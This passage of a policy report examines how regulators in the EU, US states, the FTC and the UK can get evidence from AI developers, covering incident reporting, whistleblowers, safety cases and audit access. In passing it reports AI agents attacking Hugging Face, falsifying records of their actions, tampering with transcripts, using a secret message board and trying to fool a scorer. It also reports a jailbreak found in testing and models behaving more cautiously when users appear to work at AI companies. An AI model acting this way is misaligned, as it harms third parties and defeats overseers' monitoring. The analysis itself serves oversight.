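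The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used more conventional powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) also reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

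The FTC can question people directly, which the AI Act doesn't expressly allow the European Commission to do. An executive under oath can't easily avoid a follow-up question, and internal emails might show whether the company believed its own public statements. But the FTC investigates under its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it has to connect what it finds to harm or deception of consumers. It also has no specialised power to evaluate models like the power Article 92 gives the Commission.

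Members of Congress have proposed broader powers, but none of their bills is law. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest developers, and OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

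### Voluntary access in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 as part of its science and technology department, has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It has still tested many leading models, often before release. It can examine open models as freely as anyone else, but it depends on agreements with developers to test closed ones.

These agreements can give testers much more access than a public API does. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving the institute and its American counterpart several versions of a system, from one without safeguards to one with all of them. Anthropic also gave them internal documents and the scores that its classifiers assigned to their prompts. With this access, testers can tell whether the model refused a prompt or a filter blocked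 it.

The institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shows that voluntary testing can find problems that paid testers missed. But the institute can't compel a developer to hand over weights or training records, allow more time for testing, or delay a launch because of what it finds. A developer could also stop cooperating after a critical report. The British government would then have to negotiate, pass a law or rely on whatever its general powers allow.

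### The powers compared

| Regime | What it can compel | When in a model's life | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and information; model access, including weights and hosting infrastructure; no express power to question staff | After release; its reach before release is disputed | Information requests to more than 30 companies; no announced evaluation or fine |
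| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use; no right to model access or weights | Internal use and after release | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | From 2027, while the developer is covered | Registration open, duties not yet in force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |
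| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing on its own terms; developers give model access voluntarily, under pressure from export controls | Up to 30 days before release | OpenAI limited a release at the government's request; export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony relevant to unfair or deceptive practices | No fixed stage | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and demands for testimony |
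| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; developers decide what access to give | Often before release, sometimes after | Regular voluntary testing |

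## Which rules regulators can enforce with the evidence they can get

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large AI developer for each violation of SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but someone first has to notice the violation. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework, though hardly anyone outside the company can see whether its staff follow it.

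### Five duties and the evidence for each

| Duty | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it | Could an outsider notice unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A missing or incomplete document | Everyone | Yes |
| Follow the framework | Test results, logs and internal decisions that reveal a skipped step | The developer | Rarely, unless the developer's own publications conflict |
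| Report serious incidents | Logs of the incident, and the date when staff discovered it | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Only if the harm is visible outside the company |
| Declare training above a compute threshold, or stay below it | Records of chip use, cloud bills and training logs | The developer and any cloud company it uses | Sometimes, if the total is far from the threshold |
| Prevent a given behaviour | An output that shows the behaviour | Whoever receives the output | Yes for a public model, no for an internal one |

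If a developer's safety framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", a regulator will struggle to show that the developer broke that commitment. Ambiguous wording has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied this and told Fortune (2026) that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its safety framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders could argue about this case because OpenAI publishes its framework and its safety reports. If the company had skipped an internal test without disclosing it, they would have had nothing to compare.

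Sometimes only the developer knows that a commitment applies. In August OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. If OpenAI had continued that work without announcing the test results, outsiders would have had no reason to ask about them.

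For compute thresholds, a rough estimate is often good enough. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An outsider whose estimate is 4 × 10^25 operations, and could be off by a factor of two either way, can conclude that the model is above the EU's threshold and below California's. With an estimate of 9 × 10^25, the outsider couldn't tell whether the model is above California's threshold. Even so, an expert report that California commissioned said compute might be the most attractive basis for deciding which models to regulate, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). The report warned that criteria such as a company's number of employees could miss important developers. A duty to stay below a threshold is harder to enforce than a duty to declare, because it gives the developer a reason to hide the whole training run.

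Outsiders can most easily enforce rules about what a public model does. Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes two such rules that took effect in the EU in August. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI, and developers must put machine-readable marks in the content their systems generate, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add them. One conversation can show that a chatbot doesn't identify itself as an AI, and anyone with a suitable detector can check a few hundred images for the marks.

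An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content about people without their consent was also due to begin on 2 December. One output could again be strong evidence, but researchers generally can't test for child sexual abuse material themselves, since producing it is a crime. Police and victims are more likely to find the evidence. For less extreme behaviour, such as bad medical advice, a regulator will usually care about how often it happens, which outsiders can't estimate well without a sample of real conversations.

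### Why SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face found out about the July attack before OpenAI did. It detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED. Forlini (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public the next day.

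A reporting duty would not have made this faster. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, the law gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. Because the period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, a company with poor monitoring can miss an attack for months without breaking the reporting rule. A legislator who wanted earlier reports would also have to require better monitoring.

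In fact, California did not expect a report at all. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
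- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and caused no reported damage on that scale, so only the provision on deception might have applied. There is a reasonable case that it did, because the agents falsified records of their actions and the benchmark they were working on was designed to test hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the company, or that the attack didn't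 show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a duty to report under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois, but Goyal and colleagues say it did not.

California could close the gap by defining an incident by what the model did, such as breaking into another organisation's computers, instead of by how many people it hurt. Aviation regulators similarly collect reports of near misses so that they can find faults before they cause a crash. Officials would have more reports to read, though, and Inside Global Tech notes that the state's experts had warned that reportable events are hard to define and that the state would need enough staff to monitor the reports. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but has since asked for a stronger law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to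 strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, publicly criticised the fact that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. According to Gao, he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI also notified the EU under the AI Act, but it isn't clear whether it did so before publishing the post. Benifei's complaint fairly describes how much the EU depends on developers, but it is less fair as a criticism of the AI Office, which could not yet demand information in July. Even an immediate report would have given the EU very little extra warning, because OpenAI had known of its own role for only about a day when it published the post.

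The public might also have learned less from a mandatory report than from the blog post. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only a yearly summary without the companies' names. The statute's text, as reproduced by CounselStack, also requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. So outside researchers couldn't use these reports to check a particular company's account.

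### Penalties for false statements

When regulators can't check a claim directly, they can still deter developers from lying by penalising false statements. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their own frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Suppose a developer says it monitors every agent its staff run, which no regulator can confirm from outside. If an email disclosed in a later lawsuit shows that the monitor was off all spring, the regulator can penalise the developer for the statement without proving that any agent did harm.

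This approach still depends on the truth eventually coming out. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of that, a maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, a quarter of what OpenAI spent on free computing for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's maximum penalty for misleading answers to the Commission's information requests is a stronger deterrent, at 3% of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the same 10% chance would mean an expected cost of up to €30 million.

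Regulators can enforce a rule against false statements only if the statements are specific enough to be disproved. A developer that fears penalties may replace "we monitor every agent" with "we take monitoring seriously", which a regulator could not disprove. The law therefore has to specify which facts developers must state. SB 53 exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so the Attorney General may need evidence of what the developer knew.

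ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes California's experts, who cite the tobacco industry as evidence that transparency alone isn't enough and that governments need independent ways to verify companies' claims. The tobacco companies' own research contradicted what they told the public about smoking, but most of that research became public only after leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s.

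### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can reveal things that no outside test would, such as that somebody switched off a monitor. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels. But Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, a group that is ambiguously defined. An engineer on another team who came across the agents' secret message board might not be protected.

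LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps. A reported risk must meet the same high threshold of deaths or damage, and outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation. It is also unclear what would happen after a report, because the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists New York's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection.

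A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the position of such employees can be. At the start of October 2026, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's claims that the company told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

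OpenAI has not given specific reasons for the dismissals. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. It said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

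Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they write that nothing like the investigation had happened before and that the company was developing its internal rules as it went along. They say Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni had been talking to outsiders about commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says that senior staff supported this and that sensitive details were removed first. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, failed to remove the access when asked. All three deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

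Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies in force at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by giving METR the information it needed. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Their concern about colleagues is harder to rule out. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, an employee who has seen METR's main contact escorted out by a security guard will probably hesitate to volunteer anything to an evaluator.

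SB 53 would probably not have helped Korbak, because it protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, not those who talk to METR. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A regulator could make such rules a condition of any outside assessment, and extend protection from retaliation to employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

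### Records, lawsuits and safety cases

A duty to keep records lets a regulator punish a developer for missing records without knowing what they contained. If a developer has to keep all logs of its internal agents for five years and can't produce those from 12 July, it has broken the rule whatever the agents did that day. SB 53 has a narrow version of this duty. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

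Record-keeping rules still depend on the records being genuine. OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their own transcripts, and a company could do the same. As a cheap safeguard, the developer could send the regulator a cryptographic commitment to each day's logs, as it might for a model's weights. This would stop it from secretly changing the logs later, but not from falsifying them before it sent the commitment.

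Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm even when no regulator is watching. Someone harmed by an AI agent can sue, and a court can order the developer to hand over internal documents, as one did with ChatGPT's logs. But the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face detected an intrusion, but OpenAI took several more days to identify its own agents as the cause, and a less cautious company might never have admitted it. Lawsuits also work poorly when a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, or is so large that the developer couldn't pay the damages.

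A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that its agents can't attack anyone during testing. It would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. One might be that the test machines have no route to the internet, and another that a monitor would stop an agent that found one. The regulator could refuse permission because the developer had never tested the monitor against agents that falsify their logs, without having to find a dangerous agent.

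Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. A regulator that relies on AI safety cases therefore needs experts who can find the weak step in an argument, access to enough of the evidence to check it, and the authority to reject the case.

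### What the Carnegie report proposes

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and 12 colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes how California could combine some of these methods. Singer and his colleagues argue that if governments regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may happen before they act. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because companies know the most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind those practices, while public bodies check their claims.

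Singer and colleagues treat several choices that seem administrative as decisive, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. These choices affect what a regulator can prove. The Attorney General can check a company's records against a framework that names a test, a pass mark and a date, but not against a vague one. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

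So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification, because an agency that receives only summaries can check little beyond whether they are consistent. The state has begun to add verification by passing SB 813, under which it will certify independent verification organisations by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Another law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

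Eight days after the Carnegie report, California published recommendations that would rely less on trusting the companies. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

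The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. A cap would be one of the hardest rules to enforce, because the evidence is how a company's own researchers and models divide their work. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. With an estimate that rough, a regulator couldn't tell whether a company had exceeded a cap of, say, 2.5 times. If the rule instead banned specific practices, such as letting a model start a large training run without a person's approval, an inspector could at least look for records of them.

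### The case against wider access

Better enforcement usually requires more access, which developers have real reasons to resist. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and privacy as developers' main objections, and note that even API access can help outsiders copy a model, extract training data or find ways around its safeguards. Access to the weights is riskier because someone might steal them.

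Secure inspection sites protect well against the theft of weights. An auditor works on isolated machines, can run any permitted analysis, and takes away only results that someone has checked. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 800 gigabytes. If the site lets out one megabyte of results a day, smuggling all the weights out in those results would take more than 2,000 years. The machines can stay on the developer's premises, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen, but then the auditor needs a way to confirm that the developer hasn't tampered with the machines.

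The same limit does little to protect trade secrets, because a valuable training idea might fit in one sentence that an auditor can remember. Confidentiality duties and a waiting period before auditors join a competitor would reduce this risk but not remove it. Developers therefore have a better argument for restricting who sees their training methods than for refusing to let anyone test the weights.

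Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing users' conversations. An election authority that wants to know how often a chatbot gives the wrong polling date needs only a count. It could run its own classifier over the logs at a secure site and take away just the totals. But someone would still have to read a small sample of the conversations to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

Goyal and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which a developer that refuses one form of access offers more of something else. They measure which combinations of model access, data and computing power let an auditor reach the same accuracy, so that the auditor can accept any of them. For example, a developer that won't reveal its model's hidden layers could offer thousands of extra queries.

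Whether extra queries can make up for less access depends on the claim being checked. They help an auditor compare approval rates, but they don't expose answers that a developer has swapped if the auditor sees only yes or no. To work out how many extra queries make up for a given loss of access, researchers need every level of access to the models they study, along with the right answers. Nobody outside a company can do this for its newest secret model, so a regulator would have to rely on results from other models and might accept extra queries that don't make up for the access it gives up.

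Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The $400,000 of computing used in the Hugging Face investigation would be 0.4% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Skilled people are harder to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo adds that auditors mainly need access to people, so a million documents are no more use to them than none. A rule that only requires more documents could therefore cost companies money without helping anyone verify their claims.

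Closer access to a company's staff increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which those checking the company come to share its interests. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

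People also move between AI policy work and AI companies. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone biased the report's conclusions. Rotating evaluators between companies and requiring a long wait before they take a job with a developer would both reduce the risk of capture, if the state paid well enough to recruit people on those terms.

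An evaluator with an employee's access might see a better-behaved model than the public does. Krywko reports that Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to work at AI companies. Evaluators inside a company should therefore run some of their tests while posing as ordinary users.
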